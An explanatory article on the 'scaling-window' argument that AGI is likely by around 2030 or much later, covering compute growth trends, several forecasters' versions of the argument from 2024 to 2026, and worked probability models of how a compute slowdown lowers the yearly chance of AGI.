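# The scaling-window argument: why AGI might arrive by about 2030 or much later

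## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The scaling-window argument is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. For about fifteen years, developers have increased the computing power behind their largest AI systems several-fold every year, mostly by spending more, and they have hired more and more researchers to make better use of it. Proponents of the argument think this growth cannot continue at its present rate much beyond 2030, because money, electricity, chip factories and research talent will run short. They conclude that if AGI has not arrived by then, it will become less likely to arrive in any given year afterwards.

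The fullest statement is in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that Benjamin Todd wrote for the careers-advice organisation in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Todd puts the turning point somewhere between 2028 and 2032. The years up to that point, in which developers can still scale up several-fold a year, are the scaling window. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

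1. AI improves mainly because effective compute grows. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods; a full definition follows below.)
2. Effective compute grows as fast as it does because companies keep multiplying their spending, their power supply and their purchases of chips, and they cannot do so at present rates much beyond 2030.
3. Algorithmic progress will not make up the difference.
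4. AI will not remove the limits first, whether by earning enough to pay for far larger build-outs or by taking over the research.

Therefore the yearly chance of AGI falls after about 2030. The yearly chance is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

These are claims of degree. Premise 2 needs growth to drop well below its present rate, but not to stop, and how far the yearly chance falls depends on the size of the drop. Premise 4, unlike the others, is conditional. The 80,000 Hours article describes a race between the limits and AI's growing usefulness, in which either AI overcomes the bottlenecks or progress slows. The yearly chance falls if progress slows.

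### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the number of calculations available or used for AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more loosely, to include hardware, software and infrastructure.

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 25 times as much as GPT-4 took 28 months earlier, or growth of about 4x a year.

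The compute stock is the total capacity of all AI chips installed at a given time. It is measured in calculations per second, whereas training compute is a total number of calculations. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that could do the same work. For instance, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and perhaps 16 million of them were already running.

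Yearly chip output is the capacity of the AI chips made in one year, which adds to the stock. If output stays flat, the stock keeps growing, but its growth slows gradually over several years. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 of those 20 million H100-equivalents must have come from that year. If chipmakers kept producing 13 million a year and no old chips dropped out, the stock would grow by about 65% in the first year, 40% in the second and a little under 30% in the third.

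Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers achieve more with the same compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is slightly misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers "software progress".

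Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year. A year later, it trains another with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that are three times as efficient. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the old methods. Effective compute has grown 12x, which is the yearly rate that 80,000 Hours uses.

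Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they can add growth rates instead of multiplying them. A 4x yearly increase in training compute is about 0.60 orders of magnitude and a 3x yearly gain from algorithms is about 0.48, for a total of 1.08 a year. On these figures, compute supplies about 56% of the growth. *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives almost the same total, with half an order of magnitude a year each from compute and algorithms. His total leaves out "unhobbling," his term for changes, such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step, that make it far more useful but are hard to express as a multiple of compute.

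### How fast they have grown

The 4x figure for training compute may be slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, 4x a year compounds to about 1,000x, and 5x a year to about 3,000x. The evidence is weakest for the most recent part of the trend, because leading developers now disclose little about their training runs, and Epoch AI describes its data on closed models after early 2025 as limited.

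Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), derived a compatible figure from training hardware rather than from models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For 2026, it planned to use a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 chips, each about eight times as fast as an A100. Computing capacity would therefore grow roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year.

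Most of this growth came from higher spending. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in Daniel Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that chips had become only about 35% more efficient a year, while training compute had grown fourfold a year. 80,000 Hours splits the fourfold rise into 2.5x from spending, 1.3x from faster chips and another 1.3x from fitting chips better to AI work. In orders of magnitude, spending accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth. Premise 2 matters so much because companies can sustain this largest component only by spending more each year.

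Total compute has grown more slowly. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grows 3x a year, which fits the tripling of the stock in 2025. The rate looks lower over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips has risen about 2.3x a year since 2019. The capacity of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

Training compute could grow faster than the total stock of compute because developers gave training a rising share of it, partly by training for longer. Epoch AI found that developers have lengthened their frontier training runs by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and a cluster that runs for six months performs twice as many calculations as the same cluster running for three. Dividing the 5x annual growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves about 3.6x a year, almost exactly Nesov's rate for the machines alone. The rest of the gap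 with the 3x growth of the stock, a factor of about 1.2 a year, would come from developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips for a single run. These numbers have wide errors, and the split between the two causes could easily be different.

Neither source of extra growth can last. A training run that goes on too long loses to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on the current trend runs reach that length around 2027. A developer's share of the world's chips can't exceed 100%. There is still some room to grow, since OpenAI had perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. But OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year while the world's stock grew 3x. Epoch AI considers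 a case in which two companies start with 20% of the stock and keep growing at those relative rates, and within five years they hold about 80%. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as everyone's. Training compute would therefore slow from 4x or 5x a year towards 3x even if chip factories kept to their present trend, and under premise 2, that 3x growth would slow too.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three rates. The usual figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues, which estimates that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, or increase it about 2.7x a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to 6.3x to 1.8x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x, based on the falling price of running openly available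 models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and its estimates are higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

Those studies mostly miss gains from the later stages of training, where developers teach a finished language model to reason and carry out tasks. Including these gains, Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 10x, effective compute grows 50x a year. Raw compute then supplies only about 40% of the growth in orders of magnitude, so a slowdown in chips would seem to matter less.

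Multiplying the two factors to get 12x assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When an improvement helps more at larger scale, the historical record can look like a steady stream of new ideas even though much of the gain came from adding compute to a few old ones. These experiments were tiny by current standards, and applying them to frontier models means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, so they give reason to doubt the simple multiplication but don't provide a figure to replace it. The 12x figure is best read as a round number within a wide range.

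### Two claims that people confuse with it

The scaling-window argument concerns how the chance of AGI is spread over time, so someone can accept all of it and still think AGI by 2030 is unlikely. A forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance in each year from 2027 to 2030 and 2% in each year after that. The yearly chance then falls by more than half when the window closes, as the argument requires, but the total chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is under 20%. Nesov argues that a slowdown is coming without predicting AGI inside the window, and warns that if scaling falls short, the wait could last decades.

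The other is that scaling has already stopped working, which is close to the opposite of premise 1. If extra compute no longer improved AI, slower growth in compute would not slow progress, and there would be no reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall around 2030. Reports that AI has "hit a wall" are about how much each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI, while the scaling-window argument is about how long each tenfold increase takes. At growth of 12x a year, it takes roughly eleven months, and it would take longer once growth slowed.

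The confusion is understandable because growth has slowed in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. 80,000 Hours attributes this to developers finding better uses for the compute, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that more pretraining still improves models. Mythos scored well ahead of trend, probably because of a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly after 2028, since chips will keep improving and companies can train new models even on a fixed amount of compute.

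### What the main authors mean by AGI

The dates depend on how AGI is defined, and the main authors do not share a definition. 80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, a somewhat higher bar than matching humans. Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and accepts that robotics might take longer. Nesov does not define AGI and writes instead about "crucial capability thresholds" and a transformative commercial success.

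The event being forecast can change even within one article. In its conclusion, 80,000 Hours describes a falling yearly probability that AI "capable of contributing to AI research" will arrive. Read literally, that has already happened. The same article reports OpenAI's statement that its strongest internal model can do the work of a human intern, and a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated their coding speed-up at 4x. The conclusion makes sense only for a higher threshold, either AI that can largely replace human researchers or AGI as the article defines it.

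The gap between those two thresholds may be short, but it matters because the window closes around 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work 80,000 Hours relies on, expects an automated coder between 2027 and 2030, and AI that is better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. If the automated coder came in 2029, Aschenbrenner's kind of AGI might arrive inside the window, and the broader kind might not arrive until 2032.

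## Who has made the argument, 2024 to 2026

Forecasters tied the arrival of AGI to amounts of compute well before the scaling-window argument took its present form. In the biological-anchors method, which 80,000 Hours describes as popular several years ago, a forecaster estimates how much compute it takes to train a human brain and then asks when the largest AI models will pass that amount. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known use of the method, also included a limit on what developers would be willing to spend. The scaling-window argument adds that developers increase compute far more in the years before they reach that limit than in the years after.

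### Aschenbrenner's one-time gains

*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay series from June 2024, covers that step in an addendum of about two pages to its first chapter. The addendum is titled "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust" (OOMs are orders of magnitude). In it, Aschenbrenner explains that he used to be sceptical of short timelines. Because nobody knows what AGI requires, he thought it sensible to spread the probability over many decades, and putting most of it on the current one looked to him like the classic mistake of thinking one's own time is special.

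Aschenbrenner came to think that he should spread the probability of AGI over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years. People don't know how many more orders of magnitude AGI needs, and developers cross them at a very uneven rate. Even in the heyday of Moore's law, computer chips improved by only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by about five in four years and more than ten over the decade. Someone who is unsure whether AGI needs three more orders of magnitude or eight should therefore give the 2020s a large share of the probability, even if they don't think the decade is special in any other way.

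Aschenbrenner argued that the pace can't last because it comes from gains that developers can make only once. The clearest example is spending. A million dollars for a model once seemed outrageous, but he expected computing clusters to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which he thought was roughly the most that large companies, or the economy as a whole, could afford. After that, budgets could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year, and another tenfold increase would take more than a century.

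Aschenbrenner treated hardware in the same way. AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them, moving from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, adapting those to the transformer, and cutting the precision of the numbers from 64 or 32 bits to 8. By about 2030 the chips would be fully specialised and that source of extra speed would be gone. Research talent runs out more gradually. Algorithms improve quickly while companies keep increasing their spending and hiring, but companies can't keep doing so once most of the best technical graduates already work on AI. He called this the hardest part to predict and the main source of uncertainty about the 2030s.

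His conclusion is weaker than his heading. He wrote that AGI "might be a long way out" if the scale-up does not produce it in the next five to ten years (by 2029 to 2034, counting from 2024), and his chart of effective compute shows a "slow slog" only after the early 2030s. He allowed that readers might disagree about the median date, but thought they should accept that the single most likely year for AGI is in or around the late 2020s. He credited Matthew Barnett with a similar chart, which compared compute alone with biological bounds, so his argument draws fairly directly on the older method.

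The addendum gives only rough projections of effective compute and does not estimate the yearly chance of AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the series useful but noted that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". The 2% growth figure assumes that AI has not yet sped up the economy. In his next chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would automate AI research and probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. He therefore forecasts the slow slog only if scaling has failed to produce AGI.

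### Three versions in 2025

Todd's article first appeared in March 2025 and filled in much of what Aschenbrenner had left out. The first limit it covered was money. Google, Microsoft and Meta were already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters for 2028. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, more than any of them earned in a year, and the next would cost trillions. By then, AI would have to be a top military priority or be earning trillions itself. Todd also covered electricity, chip production and latency, the delay in moving data between chips, which may cap the size of a single training run. He concluded that growth in compute would most likely slow around 2028–2032. He thought the research workforce could easily keep growing until the end of the decade, but that its growth would slow in the early 2030s unless AI could replace researchers by then.

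He also estimated that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, developers would need more than 14 years, not two and a half, to repeat the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That looks too pessimistic on his own numbers. At 12x a year, effective compute grows about 500-fold in 2.5 years. If compute and efficiency each grew 50% a year, effective compute would grow 2.25x a year and achieve the same 500-fold increase in under eight years. The 14-year estimate is right only if effective compute grows 50% a year in total.

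Two months later, Nesov made a narrower and more pessimistic case in *Slowdown After 2028*. He argued that funding cannot keep multiplying beyond about 2029 unless AI has achieved a transformative commercial success. Without that success, compute would grow only as fast as chip price-performance improves, and repeating the 2022–2028 scale-up would take until about 2050. Aschenbrenner's ceiling is a share of the whole economy, which AI companies would reach even if investors remained enthusiastic. In Nesov's scenario, funding stops multiplying earlier because AI has disappointed the people paying for it.

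Nesov also worried that natural text would run out at about the same time, so later increases in compute would improve models less. He thought reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might only draw out abilities that a model already had from pretraining, which would limit what it could add. He expected the question about reinforcement learning to be mostly settled by 2028.

Progress has been faster than that, at least in mathematics. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting that reinforcement learning accounted for most training compute and that AI had solved hundreds of the most important mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. Todd also thinks reinforcement learning largely solves the data shortage, since a model can attempt 100,000 problems and developers can train the next model on its correct solutions. He is less sure about work whose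 results are hard to check. The evidence so far is that the method helps "at least a bit" there, so Nesov's doubt is still somewhat plausible for that kind of work.

A commenter on Nesov's post agreed that growth in compute would slow but expected the effects to show later, because developers take time to learn how to use much larger clusters and algorithmic progress keeps some momentum after compute levels off. If growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter expected AI progress to be obviously slower only by 2031 or 2032. On this view, a year or two of fast progress after 2030 would not refute the scaling-window argument.

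Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, argued in a June 2025 essay that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He wrote that training compute had grown more than 4x a year but could not keep doing so beyond this decade, because chips, power and the share of GDP spent on training would each limit it. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements, at least within deep learning.

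Patel used Aschenbrenner's phrase "this decade or bust", but added that by "bust" he really meant "lower marginal probability per year". That version is easier to defend than the slogan because it requires only that the yearly chance of AGI falls, while "craters" requires a steep fall. Patel also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", which is a different claim. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The yearly chance rises to a peak and then declines gradually, with no break in 2030 or any other year. Patel gave no yearly figures that would show which of the three he meant.

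He did not forecast AGI inside the window, either. He thought the ability AI most lacked was learning on the job, and that without it AI could do many separate tasks but could not work as an employee. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032, two years after he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply. If such abilities arrived later, he thought the world might stay relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

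### Revisions in 2026

By the time Todd revised the article in October 2026, the argument that a lack of money would limit scaling had weakened. His first version put revenue from frontier AI at more than $10 billion, and by the revision it was running at about $100 billion a year. Todd acknowledges that people often cite the cost of training as an obstacle, and that a further hundredfold scale-up would take trillions of dollars, but he replies that AI could be earning trillions within one to three years on current trends. 80,000 Hours now considers chip production the bigger obstacle, particularly the supply of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips and come from a single company, ASML.

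Todd's dates hardly changed between the two versions of his article. In 2025, he expected the drivers of AI progress to continue "until 2028 and perhaps until 2032", and in 2026 until "at least 2028". Both versions place the decisive period around 2028–2032, and both contain the same central sentence, that the yearly probability "decreases substantially" if the threshold has not been reached by then. His hedging about the slowdown is less consistent. In the revised article, he sees a "good chance" that growth in compute starts to slow after 2028, but a few paragraphs earlier he writes that present trends will "most likely" run into bottlenecks shortly after that year.

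Todd more clearly softened the consequences. In the first version, he described two futures, one in which AI has transformative effects by around 2030 and one in which progress slows, and mentioned in passing that a hybrid of the two could push AGI into the early 2030s. In the revised 80,000 Hours article, he treats the hybrid as a full scenario and gives it nearly a third of the probability. If transformative systems have not arrived by 2029, progress starts to slow, but developers who are close by then probably still build an automated coder in the early 2030s. AGI may follow a year later or take another three to ten years.

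Todd also changed his estimate of the slower pace. He now expects two years' worth of progress to take five to seven years if growth in compute and the research workforce both slow dramatically. That fits the corrected arithmetic above, in which about six years at 2.25x a year match two years at 12x.

In both versions, right after saying that the probability falls, Todd warns that progress will slow gradually rather than suddenly halt. He points to the AI Futures Project, whose model also has growth in compute slowing gradually. Critics who object that growth will taper therefore disagree more with the slogan than with him.

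*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), a later post by Nesov, revises his own account further than Todd did. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors.) Nesov now expects the slowdown to come in two stages. From about 2028, companies can no longer multiply yearly chip output as they did between 2022 and 2027, because they run short of skilled labour and of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, ASML's most advanced lithography machines. The compute stock keeps growing for several more years. Around 2032, owners start to retire old chips almost as fast as new ones arrive. Nesov dates the big slowdown from this point, when the stock begins to grow much more slowly.

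Nesov's 2026 argument has compute slowing even if demand is enormous, whereas in his 2025 version a great commercial success would have kept the scale-up going. The difference is that money can't quickly produce more EUV machines or people who know how to use them. This makes the slowdown in compute a firmer prediction than it was, but it has less bearing on when AGI arrives, because Nesov now thinks AGI is likely between 2028 and 2032, before the main slowdown.

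Nesov uses "AGI" to mean something more limited than the usual definitions suggest. These systems would reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people and could learn any skill, but only by training their next version, which takes weeks or months each time. Scarce compute would slow their improvement until robots had expanded industry enough to supply far more of it. Nesov therefore argues that superintelligence could take until the 2040s even after AGI has arrived. A paradigm-breaking invention could bring it forward at any time, and he gives even odds of a takeoff by 2032. Without such an invention, the slowdown in his account lengthens the period between AGI and superintelligence, while in the other authors' accounts it delays AGI itself.

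Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read and borrow from one another. Todd recommends Aschenbrenner's first chapter, and Dwarkesh Patel repeated its slogan. 80,000 Hours cites what the chip analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview about the limit on lithography machines. Nesov's own calculation in 2025 gave a similar date for the start of the slowdown, which is some support, but he started from the same few years of rapid growth in spending.

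### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026, Patel brought his forecast forward. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a higher bar than AGI, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

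AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel grants that AI is much better at settling well-defined questions than at inventing new theories. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can measure that. He describes much of this research as connecting ideas from neighbouring fields and persisting until one of the combinations works.

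He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. AI does best on well-scoped tasks, so the figure may overstate the gain for research as a whole. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel conceded that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He still expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

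Most of this concerns the expected date and does not undermine the scaling-window argument. In 2025, Patel held that if AGI had not arrived by about 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year would fall. He can still hold that while thinking AGI is much more likely to arrive before then. But he has changed his mind about premise 4, that AI will not take over the research before the limits bind. Replying to the June 2025 essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, had argued that algorithmic progress would accelerate once AI could outperform human programmers. The learning on the job that Patel expected in 2032 might then come within the same year. By November 2026, Patel largely agreed.

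Patel's new reasoning weakens one part of his old argument. In 2025, he expected researchers to have used up the easy algorithmic gains by the time growth in compute slowed. He now thinks AI can find many more easy gains in AI research, which suggests that human researchers have left more of them than he supposed. If so, the end of the window matters less. If automated research arrived in 2032, after growth in compute had slowed, progress could speed up just when he had expected it to slow, and the yearly chance of AGI would rise. For the chance to fall as Patel originally described, the slowdown in compute would also have to delay the automation of research or limit what automated researchers could achieve.

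The table compares the statements that put a date on the slowdown.

| Author and date | When growth slows | Which limit binds | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | End of the decade to early 2030s | Spending, chip specialisation and research talent | Progress several times slower; AGI may be a long way off |
| Todd, March 2025 | 2028–2032 | Money, then power, chips and latency | Yearly chance falls substantially; progress slows gradually |
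| Nesov, May 2025 | 2027–2029 | Funding, unless AI is a great commercial success; natural text | Slower scaling, possibly for decades |
| Patel, June 2025 | After 2030 | Chips, power and share of GDP | Yearly chance "craters", or at least falls |
| Nesov, 2026 | From 2028, and more sharply from 2032 | EUV machines and skilled labour, then the retirement of old chips | AGI probably exists but improves slowly until robots expand industry |
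| Todd, October 2026 | After 2028 | Chip-making equipment, then power | Gradual slowing, with AGI still plausible in the early 2030s |

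## How slower growth in compute would lower the yearly chance of AGI

Aschenbrenner advised spreading the probability of AGI over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. A little algebra shows why this makes the yearly chance of AGI fall as compute growth slows. Suppose AGI arrives when effective compute passes an unknown threshold. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so that x rises by 1 with each order of magnitude. Let F(x) be a forecaster's probability that the threshold lies at or below x. The density, f(x), is the forecaster's probability per order of magnitude near x.

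If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, developers cross a stretch of length g in the coming year, and the probability that the threshold lies in that stretch is about g · f(x). But developers have already reached x without producing AGI, which rules out all the lower thresholds. The forecaster therefore has to divide by the probability that remains:

yearly chance ≈ g · f(x) / (1 − F(x))

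The part after g is the chance of AGI per order of magnitude, given that it hasn't arrived yet. It depends on how far developers have got, which doesn't change on the day that growth slows. Only g, which depends on how fast they are moving, changes that day, so the yearly chance falls in proportion. If g falls by two-thirds, so does the yearly chance. The proportional fall is the same for optimists and sceptics, because someone who puts twice as much probability on the next order of magnitude has twice the yearly chance both before and after the slowdown.

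In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a general version for problems such as fusion power and machine superintelligence, whose difficulty people can't estimate even to the nearest order of magnitude. He proposed treating the solution as equally likely to come in any doubling of the resources spent, within some plausible range. If people have spent z units without success and the range ends at y, the next unit succeeds with probability 1/(z · (ln y − ln z)). Multiplying this by the units added in a year gives the growth rate divided by ln y − ln z, the part of the range still to cross. This is the formula above for an evenly spread threshold.

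Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He treated AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and lowered his estimate of that chance a little after every failure. In the version based on compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train any model so far. If training compute grows 4x a year, there are about 139 trials a year, compared with about 41 if it grows 1.5x a year.

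Under one set of assumptions about how hard AGI is, Davidson compared two futures that differed only in spending. The largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million in the first and $100 billion in the second. Allowing for cheaper chips, compute would grow by about 3.3 orders of magnitude after 2020 in the first case and 6.3 in the second. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 7% in the first case and 13% in the second, so nearly twice as many orders of magnitude gave nearly twice the probability.

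Davidson justified counting percentage increases with a standard economic model in which past progress can make further progress easier, but not so much easier that a steady input would produce exponential growth. In that model, each 1% increase in compute raises the level of AI technology by a fixed percentage. He assumed that each of these percentage increases in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, which he acknowledged is "not a trivial claim". One could instead give equal absolute increases in technology equal chances of producing AGI, so that later percentage increases count for more. Davidson rejected this partly because it concentrates the uncertainty about AGI in too few orders of magnitude.

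### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it covers 1.08 orders of magnitude, or 9.0% of the range, each year. If growth in training compute slows to 1.5x a year while algorithms still improve 3x, effective compute grows 4.5x and covers 5.4%. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5x, effective compute grows 2.25x and covers 2.9%.

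These percentages are the probabilities that someone at the start would give to AGI arriving in each later year. The yearly chance is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then. The two are equal in the first year. After that the yearly chance is higher, because each year without AGI rules out part of the range and makes the rest more likely. The table shows both for compute that grows 12x a year from the start of 2027 and slows at the start of 2031.

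| Year | Slows to 4.5x: probability seen from 2027 | Slows to 4.5x: yearly chance | Slows to 2.25x: probability seen from 2027 | Slows to 2.25x: yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2030 | 9.0% | 12.3% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| 2031 | 5.4% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 2035 | 5.4% | 12.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 2040 | 5.4% | 36% | 2.9% | 7.8% |

Without a slowdown, the yearly chance of AGI in 2031 would have been 14.0%. The slowdown lowers it to 8.5% in the milder case and 4.6% in the more severe one, which is the proportional cut that the formula gives. The chance then climbs again, and in the milder case it passes its 2030 level by 2035. It rises because the example assumes that 12 orders of magnitude are certain to be enough, so the chance has to approach 100% as developers near the end of that range.

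Someone who doesn't believe in a fixed upper limit might give every further order of magnitude of compute the same chance of producing AGI, however many have already failed. If that chance also works out to 9.0% a year when compute grows 12x a year, the yearly chance stays at 9.0% until the slowdown, then drops to 5.5% or 3.0% and stays there. It takes a little over seven years to reach an even chance of AGI at 9.0% a year, and more than 22 years at 3.0%.

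In Davidson's framework the tail is even longer, because each failure also lowers the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds. In one version, he defined trials as increases in total research effort and assumed that the number of AI researchers grows 12.9% a year until 2100, then stays constant. This gave a 40% probability that AGI takes more than 150 years from the field's start in 1956, and a 28% probability that it takes more than 1.2 million years. The second figure shows how much probability such a model can push into the far future once the number of researchers stops growing, but it should not be read as a forecast.

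The right shape depends on how the chance of AGI per order of magnitude of compute changes as AI gets better. Growth of 2.25x a year is about a third of 12x when measured in orders of magnitude, so the chance per order of magnitude would have to triple to cancel the slowdown. With growth of 4.5x, an increase of two-thirds would be enough. That could well happen. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people usually learn more from their work than the fact that it hasn't succeeded yet. If growth slowed when AI could already do most cognitive tasks, forecasters would have good reason to think the next order of magnitude was more likely to be sufficient than the last one.

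### Why one slowdown need not give two peaks

The probability of AGI in a particular calendar year, seen from the start, is g · f(x). If the density f(x) is flat, as in the table, or falling, a single drop in g makes this probability step down and then stay level or decline. AGI is then less likely to arrive in 2031 than in 2030, and no later year is more likely than 2031. One slowdown therefore doesn't produce a bimodal distribution, although "by 2030 or much later" sounds like one, with a peak around 2030 and another decades later.

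A forecast would have two peaks if the plausible thresholds fell into two clusters. Cotton-Barratt expected a forecaster's distribution to have a single peak unless they had distinct ideas about how someone might solve the problem. Davidson's report contains two such ideas. One is that AGI takes roughly as much computation as a human brain performs by age 30, which he put at 10²⁴ FLOP. The other is that it takes as much as all the nervous systems in the course of evolution, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A forecaster who believed one or the other was about right, and gave little weight to anything between, would have two peaks 17 orders of magnitude apart even if growth never slowed. Compute would cross that gap in about 16 years if it grew 12x a year and about 48 years at 2.25x, so a slowdown would move the peaks further apart in time.

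These particular clusters are out of date, since GPT-4 used about 20 times the lower amount. People who disagree about AGI today are more likely to disagree about whether present methods need only a few more orders of magnitude of compute or lack something that will take far longer to find.

Growth that speeds up again would also give a second peak, for instance if robots expanded industry as in Nesov's scenario.

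A single cluster of probability can also produce two peaks if growth in compute slows before developers reach it. Suppose a forecaster in 2027 uses a bell curve centred eight orders of magnitude above that year's compute, with a standard deviation of three, and growth falls from 12x to 2.25x a year at the start of 2031. The probability that AGI arrives in a given year is 5.4% for 2030 and 2.4% for 2031, then rises to a broad second peak of 4.7% around 2041. The yearly chance, which assumes AGI has not already arrived, falls from 5.7% to 2.7% but passes its 2030 level again by 2037 and reaches 9% in 2041.

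This forecaster accepts the formula and the slowdown but still should not say "this decade or bust". To expect the yearly chance to stay low, the forecaster must also think that the window covers a good share of the plausible thresholds. Aschenbrenner did think so, but that is a separate claim from saying that growth will slow.

### When nobody knows the date of the slowdown

The drops so far have been sudden because the examples fix the date. Suppose instead that the slowdown is equally likely to begin at the start of any year from 2029 to 2033, and that the yearly chance is 9.0% before it and 3.0% afterwards. A forecaster has to average over the five cases. Their yearly chance is then 9.0% in 2028, 7.8% in 2029, 6.6% in 2030, 5.3% in 2031, 4.1% in 2032 and 3.0% in 2033. (These numbers allow for the fact that a case with longer fast growth is slightly less likely to get to 2032 without AGI.)

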